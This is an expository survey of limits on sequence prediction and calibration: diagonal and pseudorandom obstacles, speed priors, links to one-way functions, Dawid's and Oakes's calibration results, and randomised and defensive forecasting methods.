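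The concession greatly weakens the objection. A single guess on a history of 199 bits takes 2⁴⁰⁰ steps, which exceeds Lloyd's figure, but the physical argument guarantees that the deadline is met only after bit 400. The predictor would exhaust the universe's resources before its guarantee applied. Hibbard leaves open whether a predictor that fits in the universe could learn everything the universe can generate. Legg had already said that limiting only the source's time makes the problem trivial, and suggested limiting the predictor as well.

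### The diagonal argument with a time limit

Suppose a predictor takes t(k) steps on a history of k bits. To write the first n bits of its diagonal sequence, a program runs the predictor on histories of length 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n − 1, which takes

t(0) + t(1) + … + t(n − 1)

steps, plus a small overhead for flipping each guess and recording the result. If t(k) = k², for example, the first thousand bits take about 333 million steps plus the overhead.

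Suppose a predictor learns every sequence for which some program can write the first n bits within B(n) steps, for every n. Its diagonal sequence cannot be one of these, so the predictor's total running time over the first n bits of that sequence, plus the overhead, must exceed B(n) for infinitely many n.

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if it takes at most a constant times some fixed power of the length of its input in steps. If a predictor runs in polynomial time, so does the program for its diagonal sequence. Therefore, no polynomial-time predictor can learn every sequence computable in polynomial time. Legg notes that the same reasoning applies to memory and other resources, because flipping the predicted bit uses very little of them.

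The predictor doesn't always need exponentially more time than the source. Suppose the source can take at most n² steps to write its first n bits. A predictor can run the first n programs on a numbered list for (n + 1)² steps each, then guess the next bit using the first program that outputs all the bits seen so far and one more. On any sequence within the time limit, it eventually predicts every bit correctly. Each guess takes about n³ steps, ignoring simulation overhead. At n = 1,000, one guess takes about a billion steps, while the source has taken at most a million to write all its bits so far.

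If the predictor and the source have similar resources, the predictor may still learn many of the sources it could meet, but not all, because any source that can run the predictor and do slightly more work can defeat it. Agents face the same shortage of computing resources when they try to model others of their own size.

Hibbard turns this into a game between a predictor and an *evader*, which sees the predictor's past guesses and tries to produce bits that the predictor will get wrong. For any computable time limit, he constructs a predictor that eventually predicts every evader within that limit, by simulating all of them and following the first that matches the bits so far. Reversing the output of this program gives an evader that eventually evades every predictor within the limit. Either side can therefore win if it has enough extra computing power. The evader has to infer its opponent's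 program from the opponent's moves, whereas the diagonal procedure starts with that program.

Hibbard also ran experiments with simple players that used lookup tables to learn each other's behaviour. Over a wide range of settings, one player eventually got all the computing resources and kept them. But the rules favoured this outcome, because they enlarged a player's table after a win and shrank it after a loss. More frequent random moves made the game stable. A player that chooses its bits by fair coin flips wins half the rounds on average against any opponent, but a program can only imitate coin flips, and an opponent with enough computing power can predict the bits it produces.

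### Sequences that look like coin flips

Detecting such an imitation may take far more time than producing it. A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, since nobody knows a fast way to recover them from their product. A *pseudorandom generator* is an efficient program that expands a short random string, the *seed*, into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. Johan Håstad and colleagues proved in 1999 that any one-way function can be used to build such a generator (Fortnow, 2026, *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*).

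No efficient predictor can do noticeably better than chance on a pseudorandom generator's output. Suppose a predictor guessed the thousandth bit correctly for 51% of seeds. A test could give it the first 999 bits and check its guess. The guess would be right 51% of the time on the generator's output and 50% of the time on coin flips, so the test would tell them apart.

Suppose a generator expands 256-bit seeds into strings of a million bits. Someone with unlimited time could try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds, and after a few hundred bits probably only the right seed would match the output so far. A mixture over the seeds would have a total log loss of at most 256 bits. But if the generator is secure, an efficient predictor gets about half of the million bits wrong.

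Each of these strings has a short program, consisting of the generator and the seed, but an efficient search cannot find it. *The program is still there* (2026) makes this precise for strings of ℓ² bits that a fast program of little more than ℓ bits can output. If one-way functions exist, then for large ℓ no polynomial-time search has more than a negligible chance of finding even a fast program half as long as the string. For example, a million-bit string would have a program of about a thousand bits, but the search would almost always fail to find one of 500,000 bits.

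Fortnow proves that if an efficiently computable probabilistic model has an average log loss on the generator's output no higher than that of coin-flip forecasts, then the model is itself almost identical to coin flips. The proof starts from the model's average loss on truly random strings of n bits, which is n bits plus a measure of how far the model is from coin flips. If this extra amount were not negligible, the loss would be noticeably higher on random strings than on the generator's output, so it could be used to tell them apart. Fortnow suggests that trained neural networks handle complexity similarly, by treating what they cannot compute as chance.

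The diagonal construction and pseudorandom generators thus limit prediction in different ways.

| | Diagonal sequence | Pseudorandom sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed to produce it | The predictor's program | Only that the predictor is efficient |
| Computing time | Slightly more than the predictor uses | Possibly far less than the predictor uses |
| Wrong guesses | All | About half, for most seeds |
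| Basis | A proof | The unproved assumption that one-way functions exist |

For natural data, pseudorandomness is a more serious obstacle than diagonalization, because a source can be unpredictable without containing a model of the predictor. Unlike a diagonal sequence, which defeats its predictor at every step, a pseudorandom sequence with a fixed seed eventually becomes predictable if its generator keeps within the budget of n² steps. The predictor that tries the first n programs will reach the one containing the seed, though with a 256-bit seed this may take about 2²⁵⁶ bits or more.

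### Speed priors

One way to make Solomonoff's predictor computable is to give slow programs less weight. Schmidhuber (2002) proposed a mixture that does this in *The Speed Prior*. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* describes it as a random procedure. The procedure tosses a coin until it lands heads and, if this takes i tosses, allows 2ⁱ steps of computation, so doubling the initial time limit makes it half as likely. It then runs a universal machine, tossing a coin for each input bit the machine reads and halving the remaining time at each of these tosses. The *speed prior* of a string x is the probability that the output begins with x.

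*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) studies Schmidhuber's prior and a variant the paper introduces. In the variant, a program of ℓ bits that takes t steps to write x contributes 2^(−ℓ)/t to the probability of x. A ten-bit program that takes a thousand steps contributes about one millionth, compared with 1/1024 in Solomonoff's mixture. Schmidhuber's prior doubles the length in the exponent, so the contribution is about 2^(−2ℓ)/t.

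The mixture bound from earlier shows how little accuracy this costs. If a program of ℓ bits writes the first n bits of a sequence in f(n) steps, the variant's total log loss on them is at most

ℓ + log₂ f(n).

Suppose a 500-bit program takes n² steps to output n bits. Over the first million bits, the variant of Schmidhuber's speed prior has a loss of at most 540 bits, so it makes at most 540 wrong guesses, compared with 500 under Solomonoff's bound. The variant's bound keeps growing with n, so it does not prove that the mistakes ever stop, but the share of wrong guesses tends to zero. The variant therefore weakly learns every sequence computable in polynomial time. Schmidhuber's original prior does too, with a larger bound.

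For random sources whose probabilities are easy to compute, Filan and colleagues prove that the variant makes at most on the order of √(n log n) more errors, on average, than a forecaster who knows the source. They found no comparable bound for Schmidhuber's prior and suspect that none holds. *The New AI* describes an older guarantee for Schmidhuber's prior, but that guarantee covers only data from distributions that the prior dominates.

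A program can compute both priors to any relative accuracy, which is impossible for Solomonoff's mixture. But the known methods take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for the variant. Filan and colleagues use the diagonal argument to show that neither prior has a polynomial-time approximation. If the variant had one, the approximation's diagonal sequence would be computable in polynomial time. The number of errors on that sequence could then grow only logarithmically, which is a contradiction because every guess on it is wrong.

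On any sequence computable in polynomial time, the forecasts of Schmidhuber's prior can also be approximated in polynomial time, because a fast program for the data contributes a large enough share of the total for the calculation to stop early. The prior can therefore predict all these sequences efficiently, although the power of n in its running time depends on the sequence. The time-bounded diagonal argument does not rule this out, because the prior is slow on other histories, including those in its own diagonal sequence. Partial predictors avoid the original diagonal argument in a similar way. The prior's running time still has an enormous constant factor. In Filan and colleagues' bound, a 500-bit program contributes a factor of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

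Vladimir Vovk's 1989 predictor runs in polynomial time, but it is guaranteed to work only for sources that run within a time limit chosen in advance.

### Universal prediction and cryptography

Russell Impagliazzo and Levin suggested in 1990 that efficient universal prediction is possible exactly when one-way functions do not exist, but did not publish a full proof. Later work made the connection precise using *time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a string within a given time. In *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020), Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist exactly when this quantity is hard to compute for random strings.

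Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, showed that strong learning algorithms exist if there are no one-way functions. One of these algorithms predicts most sequences generated by a program that was itself randomly generated by a short program. Such prediction is impossible if one-way functions exist, so it is possible exactly when there are no one-way functions.

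*Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) extends this from most sources to every source. It shows that if an efficient algorithm can approximate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, then one algorithm can predict the output of any randomized program in time polynomial in that program's running time. A version that is given the total number of observations in advance needs s/(ε²δ) of them, up to a constant factor, where s is the length of the source's program. Its forecasts are then within ε of the true probabilities at all but a fraction δ of the positions. Ignoring the constant factor, this is a million observations for s = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.1. But no efficient algorithm can approximate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity if one-way functions exist, so the result applies only if much of modern cryptography is insecure.

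Computing time is the main difficulty, because a learner with unlimited time needs no more observations than this. In *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States*, Hiroka, Hsieh and Shirakawa (2026) prove the same bound for sources that produce quantum systems. They also show that if a quantum counterpart of the assumption about one-way functions holds, no efficient quantum algorithm succeeds at this task with any polynomial number of observations.

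Hirahara and Nanashima also construct a family of efficient predictors without any unproved assumption. If some efficient algorithm predicts the next bits of a source to a fixed accuracy at almost all positions, then so does a predictor in this family. Each predictor divides the history into short blocks. It runs random programs for a limited time, with the earlier blocks as input, until one writes a string that begins with the bits of the current block seen so far. It then predicts that string's next bit. The blocks are short enough for the predictor to find a match quickly, although the constant factors may make the method too slow in practice.

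The diagonal argument still applies to each predictor in the family, so none of them can predict every polynomial-time source. But when one predictor fails on the source the argument constructs, another with a higher time limit can predict that source.

*Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) avoids both obstacles by changing what the learner has to predict. Data points arrive one at a time, and the learner predicts only a label for each. An unknown rule, fixed in advance, determines the labels. If the data are pseudorandom numbers and the label marks whether a number is above some threshold, the learner can find the threshold without being able to predict the next number. The rule also cannot change in response to the learner's guesses, so it cannot act as a diagonal sequence.

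The algorithm of Voitovych and colleagues works for every source within a given polynomial time limit, provided that the rule belongs to a class simple enough to learn from independent examples and that a subroutine can find a rule in the class that fits any given examples. It relies on a mixture over all fast programs, which is easy to sample from by choosing a program at random and running it. Predicting the next data point would require conditioning the mixture on the history, which they note is hard under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their bound on the number of mistakes grows exponentially with the length of the source's program, so for a 500-bit program it exceeds 2⁵⁰⁰.

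## Why no deterministic forecaster is always calibrated

No efficient predictor can correctly guess much more than half the bits of a secure pseudorandom sequence. Yet a forecast of one half at every step describes those bits well, because about half of them are 1s. Giving probabilities that match the observed frequencies is a more modest goal than learning a sequence, but no deterministic forecaster, meaning one whose forecast depends only on the history, achieves it on every sequence.

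### Calibration and selection rules

The standard example is a weather forecaster who gives the probability of rain for the next day. Rainy days count as 1 and dry days as 0. The forecaster is *calibrated* if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and the same holds for every other forecast. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) cites a study by Murphy and Winkler which found that experienced weather forecasters are, on the whole, well calibrated.

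Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every day is calibrated in this sense, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. A stricter test also compares forecasts with outcomes on other groups of days. A *selection rule* decides whether each day belongs to a group, using only the earlier weather and the forecast for that day. The rule may not use that day's outcome, since it could then select only dry days. The forecaster passes if the group is finite or if the difference between the group's average forecast and its share of rainy days tends to zero. If rain tends to come in spells, the forecaster who always says "30%" fails when the rule selects the days that follow a rainy day.

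*Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (Belot, 2013) uses a very weak test that splits days into two groups, those with a forecast chance of rain of at least 50% and the rest. If the forecasts in the first group average 70%, for example, it should rain on about 70% of those days. A forecaster who passes on both groups is *high-low calibrated*. Almost any interesting notion of calibration includes this requirement.

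### Why a Bayesian is certain of being calibrated

Dawid's 1982 theorem concerns *coherent* forecasters, whose forecasts all come from a single prior distribution by conditioning on what has happened so far. Take any selection rule, and let pₖ be the share of rainy days and πₖ the average forecast among the days selected up to day k. The theorem states that, according to the forecaster's own prior, with probability 1 either the rule selects only finitely many days or

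pₖ − πₖ → 0.

The proof uses a running total. On the n-th selected day, the total changes by the outcome minus the forecast, divided by n. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, each change has mean zero given everything that came before, because the forecast is the expected value of the outcome. The variance of the n-th change is at most 1/(4n²), and these variances add up to at most π²/24, or about 0.41. Such a total is called a martingale, and a standard theorem implies that it converges with probability 1. If the average gap between outcomes and forecasts stayed near 0.1, the total would grow without limit, roughly like 0.1 times the natural logarithm of n. More generally, Kronecker's lemma shows that the average gap must tend to zero whenever the total converges.

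The theorem applies to foolish forecasters too, because any forecasting rule determines a probability measure. Someone who forecasts a 70% chance of rain every day, and whose prior is the corresponding measure, is certain that the share of rainy days will tend to 70%, and remains certain after 10,000 dry days.

Dawid found this troubling. Suppose a forecaster names a temperature every day that tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to exceed or not. If the maximum exceeds it on 80% of days for years, most people would conclude the forecasts are too low. But according to the forecaster's own distribution, these events are independent fair coin flips, so the record is only bad luck. The forecaster cannot coherently correct for the error, because each forecast already takes the whole record into account. The distribution gives probability zero to the 80% rate continuing forever, which conflicts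 with *Cromwell's rule*, the principle that nobody should give probability zero to something that could happen.

The conflict would disappear if some prior were calibrated on every sequence, because a forecaster using it would then be justified in feeling certain of being calibrated. Dawid thought it "doubtful, although not impossible" that such a prior exists.

### Oakes's proof

Oakes, in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985), settled the question in one page. He lets the weather depend on the forecast. When the forecast is x, it rains with probability f(x), where

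f(x) = x + 1/2 if x is at most 1/2,

f(x) = 1 − x if x is greater than 1/2.

It rains with probability 80% after a forecast of 30%, 100% after a forecast of 50%, and 20% after a forecast of 80%.

The probability of rain never equals the forecast. On the first line, f(x) = x would require 1/2 to equal 0. On the second, it would require x to be 1/2, which belongs to the first line. Suppose that the forecaster says "30%" on infinitely many days. It rains on each of those days independently with probability 80%, so the share of rainy days tends to 80%. The forecaster may notice this and switch to 80%, but then it rains on only 20% of the days with the new forecast.

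This works only if the function is discontinuous. Every continuous function from [0, 1] to itself has a point where f(x) = x, and a forecaster could announce that value every day. For example, if the probability of rain were 1 − x whenever the forecast was x, a constant forecast of 50% would be calibrated.

Oakes's proof also needs the forecaster to repeat some exact value infinitely often. Forecasters who round to the nearest 10% have only eleven values to choose from, so they must repeat at least one infinitely often. But a forecaster who announces 1/2 + 1/(n + 2) on day n never repeats a value. The probability of rain is then 1/2 − 1/(n + 2), so the gap between the forecast and the probability tends to zero. This forecaster passes any given selection rule with probability 1, including both halves of the high-low test. Oakes's weather therefore does not defeat every forecaster when the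 test groups nearby forecasts together.

### Dawid's deterministic version

Dawid's comment on Oakes's note, published in the same issue, gives a version that avoids this gap and has no randomness. In that version, it rains exactly when the forecast is below one half. Later papers often call this Oakes's example, as V'yugin (2008) does in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, although the weather in Oakes's own note is random.

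It never rains on days with a forecast of at least one half, so the average forecast on those days exceeds the share of rainy days by at least one half. It always rains on the other days, so the average forecast on them is more than one half below the share of rainy days. Since there are infinitely many days, at least one of these two groups is infinite, and the forecaster is not calibrated on it.

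The resulting weather is the forecaster's diagonal sequence. For Laplace's rule it is 010101…, with the following results over the first hundred days.

| Group of days | Number of days | Average forecast | Share of rainy days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 100 | 0.490 | 0.5 |
| Forecast of at least 1/2 | 50 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Forecast below 1/2 | 50 | 0.481 | 1 |

The average forecast over all days converges to the fraction of days on which it rains. But it never rains on days when the forecast is 1/2, and it always rains on the other days.

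This test is arguably unfair, because it treats forecasts of 0.5 and 0.4999 very differently. Perchet (2013), in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences*, calls the construction "highly unstable" for this reason. His example is a forecaster who alternates between 1/2 and 1/2 − 1/n. The failure shows only if we split the forecasts at exactly 1/2. If we instead group all forecasts within 0.01 of 1/2, every day from some point on belongs to the same group, and it rains on half of those days.

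The objection is not convincing for Laplace's rule, because the rule also fails a more natural test. In 1982 Dawid suggested checking the rule on the days that follow a rainy day. In the sequence 010101…, it never rains on those days, but the forecast for each of them is exactly one half. In general, however, the sharp cut matters. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) proves that deterministic forecasts can always pass a continuous version of the test, in which a small change in a forecast only slightly changes how much the day counts towards each group. Random forecasts can also pass tests with sharp cuts.

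### What computability adds

Oakes's and Dawid's proofs assume only that the history determines the forecast, so they also apply to forecasters that aren't computable. Even a forecaster with a halting oracle is miscalibrated on some sequence.

The uncomputable mixture over all computable measures is calibrated on every computable sequence. The probability it assigns to the correct next bit converges to 1, so its average error over any infinite set of days tends to zero. But it is not calibrated on its own diagonal sequence, which must therefore be uncomputable.

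If the forecaster is computable, the bad sequence can be computable too. Comparing forecasts with one half might never finish, in which case the program can use a nearby threshold that no forecast equals, like the one Belot uses to turn a prior into a total predictor. If the test splits the days at that same threshold, the forecaster still fails by nearly one half. Another total predictor predicts this sequence perfectly, so the failure is not due to a lack of pattern in the weather.

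### How common is failure?

Mark Schervish proved in 1985, as Belot reports, that every forecaster fails the high-low test on uncountably many sequences. To construct them, we can leave the weather on every tenth day open and make it rain on the other days exactly when the forecast is below one half. The open days are too few to repair the forecaster's record on both its high and low forecasts, and there are uncountably many ways to fill them in, each giving a different sequence.

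Schervish also showed that there are uncountably many sequences on which *every* computable forecaster fails the test. He concluded that "noncalibrability is as much the normal state as calibrability".

This mattered to Dawid because he wanted to use calibration to define objective probabilities. In *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985), he proves that any two series of forecasts that meet his criterion on the same sequence must eventually agree. Suppose two forecasters were calibrated, but one gave a probability at least 0.1 higher than the other on infinitely many days. A selection rule could pick out those days, and the share of them that were rainy would have to match both forecasters' averages, which differ by at least 0.1. Dawid proposed treating the agreed values as the correct probabilities for that sequence. If no computable forecaster is calibrated on a sequence, this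 method gives it no probabilities.

His criterion requires forecasters to pass every computable selection rule. It could not require them to pass every possible rule, because for any sequence with infinitely many rainy days, some fixed list contains exactly those days. A forecaster fails the rule that selects the days on that list unless their forecasts for those days average close to 1. There are only countably many computable rules, and countably many events that each have probability 1 all occur together with probability 1. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he says he used computability only because he wanted "just a countable number of things to think about".

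Dawid used the same fact to reply to Schervish. The set of sequences on which every computable forecaster fails is very small, in the sense that any computable Bayesian gives it probability zero, being certain of passing all the computable tests.

The reply is correct, but it covers only computable priors. V'yugin's *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) constructs a program that flips coins and, with probability as close to 1 as we like, writes an infinite sequence on which every computable forecaster fails some computable test. This does not contradict Dawid's theorem, because the program may stop writing, so its output probabilities form only a semi-measure. If it always wrote an infinite sequence, they would form a computable measure, and the forecaster based on that measure would be calibrated with probability 1. A random process can therefore produce these sequences with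 high probability, even though every computable Bayesian assigns them probability 0.

Belot challenged Dawid's reply with a different notion of size. He used the game in which two players take turns extending a sequence, but allowed all infinite sequences and all strategies, including uncomputable ones. A set of sequences is *meagre* if Player 2 can always keep the result out of it, and a property is *typical* if the sequences without it form a meagre set. Belot proved that, for every forecaster, it is typical for a sequence to make that forecaster fail the high-low test.

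On each turn, Player 2 makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below one half. The turn continues until, in one of the two groups, the average forecast differs from the share of rainy days by at least a quarter. If the sequence has 100 days so far, 300 more are always enough. This happens on every turn, so in at least one group the gap reaches a quarter infinitely often and cannot tend to zero. Since there are only countably many computable forecasters, Player 2 can play this way against each of them infinitely often, so none of them is calibrated on a typical sequence.

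However, a typical property can have probability zero. For example, suppose a forecaster always says "50%" and the sequence comes from fair coin flips. With probability 1, the share of 1s tends to one half, so the forecaster is calibrated. Yet in a typical sequence, the share of 1s swings forever between values near 0 and values near 1, because Player 2 can keep pushing it either way. Anyone who treated typical properties as certain would have to be sure in advance that the share of rainy days will never settle down. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2022) makes a similar objection to Belot's wider criticism of Bayesianism, arguing that his topological conditions are self-defeating because they require extreme opinions about long-run frequencies.

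This objection seems right if we want to know how often a forecaster will fail in practice. Belot's theorem shows that an opponent who controls the weather on every other turn can always ruin a forecaster's calibration, but it doesn't show that ordinary weather will.

### What a Bayesian should believe

Belot mainly argues against the view that rational people must have coherent probabilities and update them by conditioning. On that view, he argues, rational people must be certain they will succeed at a task even when they know that success is rare among the possibilities. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), he makes the same complaint about theorems showing that Bayesians expect to converge to the truth. He concludes that these theorems make a kind of arrogance compulsory.

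In some other problems, a Bayesian can avoid the difficulty by choosing a better prior. David Freedman showed in the 1960s that when a chance process has infinitely many possible outcomes, typical priors fail to find its true probabilities in typical cases. But one special family of priors always succeeds. No such family exists for calibration, so if poor calibration on many sequences is a reason to reject a prior, it is a reason to reject every prior.

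Knowing about Dawid's construction does not help either. The forecaster's log loss on its diagonal sequence is at least one bit per day, so its prior gives that sequence probability zero. A Bayesian who suspects that the weather follows their own diagonal sequence therefore cannot give that sequence a positive prior probability.

In a comment printed with Dawid's 1982 paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but saw nothing unreasonable in it. Coherence requires only that beliefs be consistent with one another. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one is coherent, but will probably be wrong within days. Kadane added that nobody could write down the prior the theorem assumes, because it would have to account for every future discovery about the weather and the forecaster's response to it.

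Kadane's example also shows why a forecaster's certainty that it is calibrated is not evidence that it is. Every coherent forecaster has this certainty, however absurd its prior, and the 1985 proofs show that no prior can justify it on every sequence.

Dawid concluded that forecasters should treat their own probabilities as doctors treat a statistical system for diagnosis, which they use while it seems to work and change or discard when its predictions clearly conflict with the results. This seems sensible, although it means giving up strict coherence. Dawid admitted that he had no guarantee that revising forecasts this way would make a forecaster better calibrated.

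## How randomised forecasts restore calibration

A forecaster who chooses some forecasts at random can get the guarantee that Dawid lacked. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra treat forecasting as a game against nature, which picks the weather. Nature always wins if the forecaster may not randomise. They proved that randomising lets the forecaster be calibrated, to within any error chosen in advance, whatever the weather does. On a given day the forecaster might announce 70% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. The weather may depend on the whole past and on the forecaster's method, but not on the result of that day's draw.

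Hart (2022) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that journals repeatedly rejected the paper without review because its result "cannot be true", and that the paper was published seven years after the technical report.

### Exchanging who moves first

Hart found a short proof in 1995. In it, the game lasts a fixed number of days T, and the forecaster chooses from N forecasts spaced evenly from 1/(2N) to 1 − 1/(2N). With N = 10, these are 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. The forecaster's score is the average distance between each forecast and the share of rainy days among the days with that forecast, weighted by how often the forecaster used it.

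Suppose first that a "rainmaker" controls the weather and has to reveal its strategy, which may be random, before the game starts. The forecaster can then calculate the chance of rain each day and announce the nearest of the N available forecasts. Rounding moves each forecast by at most 1/(2N). Luck also makes the number of rainy days differ from its expected value, and Hart shows that this adds at most ½√(N/T) to the expected score after T days. After N³ days, this second bound is also 1/(2N), so the expected score is at most 1/N. With ten forecasts and 1,000 days, rounding and luck each contribute at most 5 percentage points.

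The real forecaster doesn't know the rainmaker's strategy, but John von Neumann's *minimax theorem* of 1928 makes knowing it unnecessary. It applies to two-player games in which each player has finitely many options and may choose among them at random. If one player has a good enough reply to every random strategy of the other, that player also has a single random strategy that is good enough against all of them.

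Having a good reply to each strategy does not ordinarily imply that one reply is good against all of them, just as every child has a mother but no woman is the mother of all children. The theorem depends on random choice. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and the first wins if the coins match. If the first player knows how likely the second is to show heads, showing the likelier side wins at least half the time. Without knowing this, the first player can still win half the time against any opponent by tossing the coin. The theorem also requires a finite game. If two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins, every strategy has a good reply, but no strategy is good against all the others.

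In the forecasting game, the theorem proves that there is a random strategy whose expected score after 1,000 days is at most 10 percentage points against any rainmaker, but it doesn't show how to calculate that strategy.

### A single randomised forecast

*Forecast Hedging and Calibration* gives a method that a person could carry out by hand. Each day the forecaster announces a chance of rain from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each of these forecasts, the forecaster tracks the *gap*, the number of rainy days that followed it minus the number it predicted. Suppose the forecaster has announced 40% on 50 days, of which 23 were rainy. The forecast predicted 20 rainy days, so its gap is +3. If 18 of the 40 days with a forecast of 50% were rainy, the gap for 50% is −2.

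If some forecast has a gap of zero, the forecaster announces it. Otherwise there must be two neighbouring forecasts where the lower has a positive gap and the higher a negative one, because the gap at 0% can't be negative and the gap at 100% can't be positive. The forecaster chooses between these two at random, with probabilities that make the average gap zero. In the example, the forecaster announces 40% with probability 0.4 and 50% with probability 0.6, so the average gap is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.

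The method is designed to keep the sum of the squared gaps small. The table gives the change in this sum for each forecast and each kind of weather.

| Forecast | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +3.96 | −2.24 |
| 50% | −1.75 | +2.25 |
| 40% with probability 0.4, otherwise 50% (average change) | +0.53 | +0.45 |

If an adversary could see the forecast before choosing the weather, they could always pick the outcome that makes the sum larger. But if they must choose before the forecast is drawn, the sum grows by only about half a point on average, whichever outcome they choose.

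The finer the grid, the less the gaps can grow. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* proves that a variant that divides each gap by the number of days it covers keeps the long-run average error within half the distance between neighbouring forecasts, or 5 percentage points here. No method can guarantee a smaller error on this grid, because if it rains at random on 5% of days, forecasts of 0% and 10% are both off by 5 points and all the others are off by more.

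The method chooses forecasts so that new errors offset old ones, without estimating what the weather is likely to do. The paper therefore calls it "backcasting".

### Defensive forecasting

The other solution needs no randomness, but it requires a test that varies continuously with the forecast. In *Defensive Forecasting*, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer describe such a test as a sceptic who bets against the forecaster. If the forecast probability of rain is p and the sceptic stakes s, the sceptic gains s(1 − p) if it rains and loses sp if it doesn't. A stake of 10 at a forecast of 0.3 wins 7 or loses 3. A negative stake is a bet on dry weather. These bets are fair if the forecasts are right, so a sceptic who becomes rich without ever risking debt has strong evidence that the forecasts are wrong. For example, a sceptic who bets on rain whenever the forecast is near 30% will become rich if it persistently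 rains on a larger share of those days.

Before each forecast, the sceptic announces a stake S(p) for every possible forecast p. If S is continuous, the forecaster can always prevent the sceptic from gaining:

1. If S(p) is zero for some p, announce that p, so that there is no bet.
2. If S is positive everywhere, announce 1. The sceptic has bet on rain at a price that leaves no profit even if it rains.
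3. If S is negative everywhere, announce 0.

These cases cover every possibility, because a continuous function that takes both positive and negative values must be zero somewhere. The forecaster can approximate that point to any precision by repeatedly halving the interval where the sign changes. A mixture of many sceptics, each testing forecasts near a different value, is also continuous, so one forecaster can defend against all of them. *Predictions as statements and decisions* traces the idea to a lemma of Levin's about tests of randomness, and credits Takemura with the first version for betting games, in 2004.

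Vovk and colleagues simplify the method to the rule

S(p) = K(p, p₁)(y₁ − p₁) + K(p, p₂)(y₂ − p₂) + …,

where p₁, p₂, … are the past forecasts and each y is 1 for rain and 0 for dry weather. The weight K(p, pᵢ) = exp(−(p − pᵢ)²/(4σ²)) is close to 1 for past forecasts near p and falls quickly with distance. The forecaster looks for a value of p at which the weighted past errors cancel out.

Suppose this rule forecasts Dawid's weather, in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below one half. Let σ be 0.01 and the first forecast 0.5. The first day is dry, so S is negative everywhere and the next forecast is 0. It then rains. The two errors, −0.5 at a forecast of 0.5 and +1 at a forecast of 0, cancel almost exactly halfway between them, so the third forecast is about 0.25. It rains again, and the following forecasts are about 0.38, 0.44 and 0.47. Once enough of these errors accumulate close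 to 0.5, the forecast rises above 0.5 and a dry day follows.

Vovk and colleagues note that if the sceptic's tests include arbitrarily narrow ones, the forecasts tend to 0.5. The forecaster still fails a test that separates forecasts at exactly one half, but nobody who reads the forecasts with limited precision can detect the failure.

### Fixed points and jumps

In Oakes's original example, no forecast equals the resulting chance of rain, because that chance jumps from 1 down to about 1/2 as the forecast rises past 1/2.

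Suppose we replace the jump with a steep line, so that the chance of rain falls from 1 at a forecast of 0.5 to 0.49 at a forecast of 0.51. Somewhere on this line the chance of rain must equal the forecast. This happens at about 0.5096, so that forecast is correct.

Randomising also helps when a sceptic's stake S jumps from positive to negative, since the sceptic may then bet whatever the forecast is. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) makes the stakes continuous by averaging them over nearby forecasts. The forecaster finds a safe point for the averaged stakes and then announces a random forecast close to it. The earlier choice between 40% and 50% works the same way, by averaging a positive gap with a negative one.

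### Weak and smooth calibration

In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, Kakade and Foster (2008) call a forecaster *weakly calibrated* if its average error tends to zero when each day's error is weighted by any function of the forecast with bounded slope. They construct a deterministic method that is weakly calibrated on every sequence. Its forecasts can be public, and any listener can make them calibrated in the ordinary sense, up to a small error, by rounding them at random. If the forecast is 0.8606, the listener rounds it to 0.87 with probability 0.06 and to 0.86 otherwise.

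*Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) uses a closely related notion, *smooth calibration*, which combines days with similar forecasts before comparing the forecasts with the weather. Suppose it rains on 10 of the 200 days with a forecast of 30.01% and on 80 of the 100 days with a forecast of 29.99%. Each forecast is badly wrong on its own, but it rains on 90 of the 300 days combined, or 30%, so the forecaster is smoothly calibrated. Foster and Hart's deterministic method achieves this for any weather, using data from only a fixed number of recent days.

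If the chance of rain is a continuous function of the forecast, most of the method's forecasts must end up near a fixed point of that function, where the forecast equals the chance of rain. Repeated halving finds such a point quickly when there are only two outcomes, but finding one may take too long when there are many. Hazan and Kakade, in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, show that an efficient method with a low error would also efficiently find approximate Nash equilibria, in which no player of a game can gain much by changing strategy alone. They consider such an algorithm unlikely to exist.

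### How fast the error shrinks

The usual measure of a forecaster's performance over T days is the total error, which is the sum of the sizes of the gaps for all the forecasts used. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) explains the classical bound using the honest forecaster in Hart's proof, who knows the chance of rain and rounds it to one of m possible forecasts. Rounding adds up to about T/m to the total error, and luck adds about √(mT). The two are equal when m is T^(1/3), which gives a total of about T^(2/3). For a million days, this means 100 possible forecasts and a total error of around 10,000, or an average of one percentage point per day.

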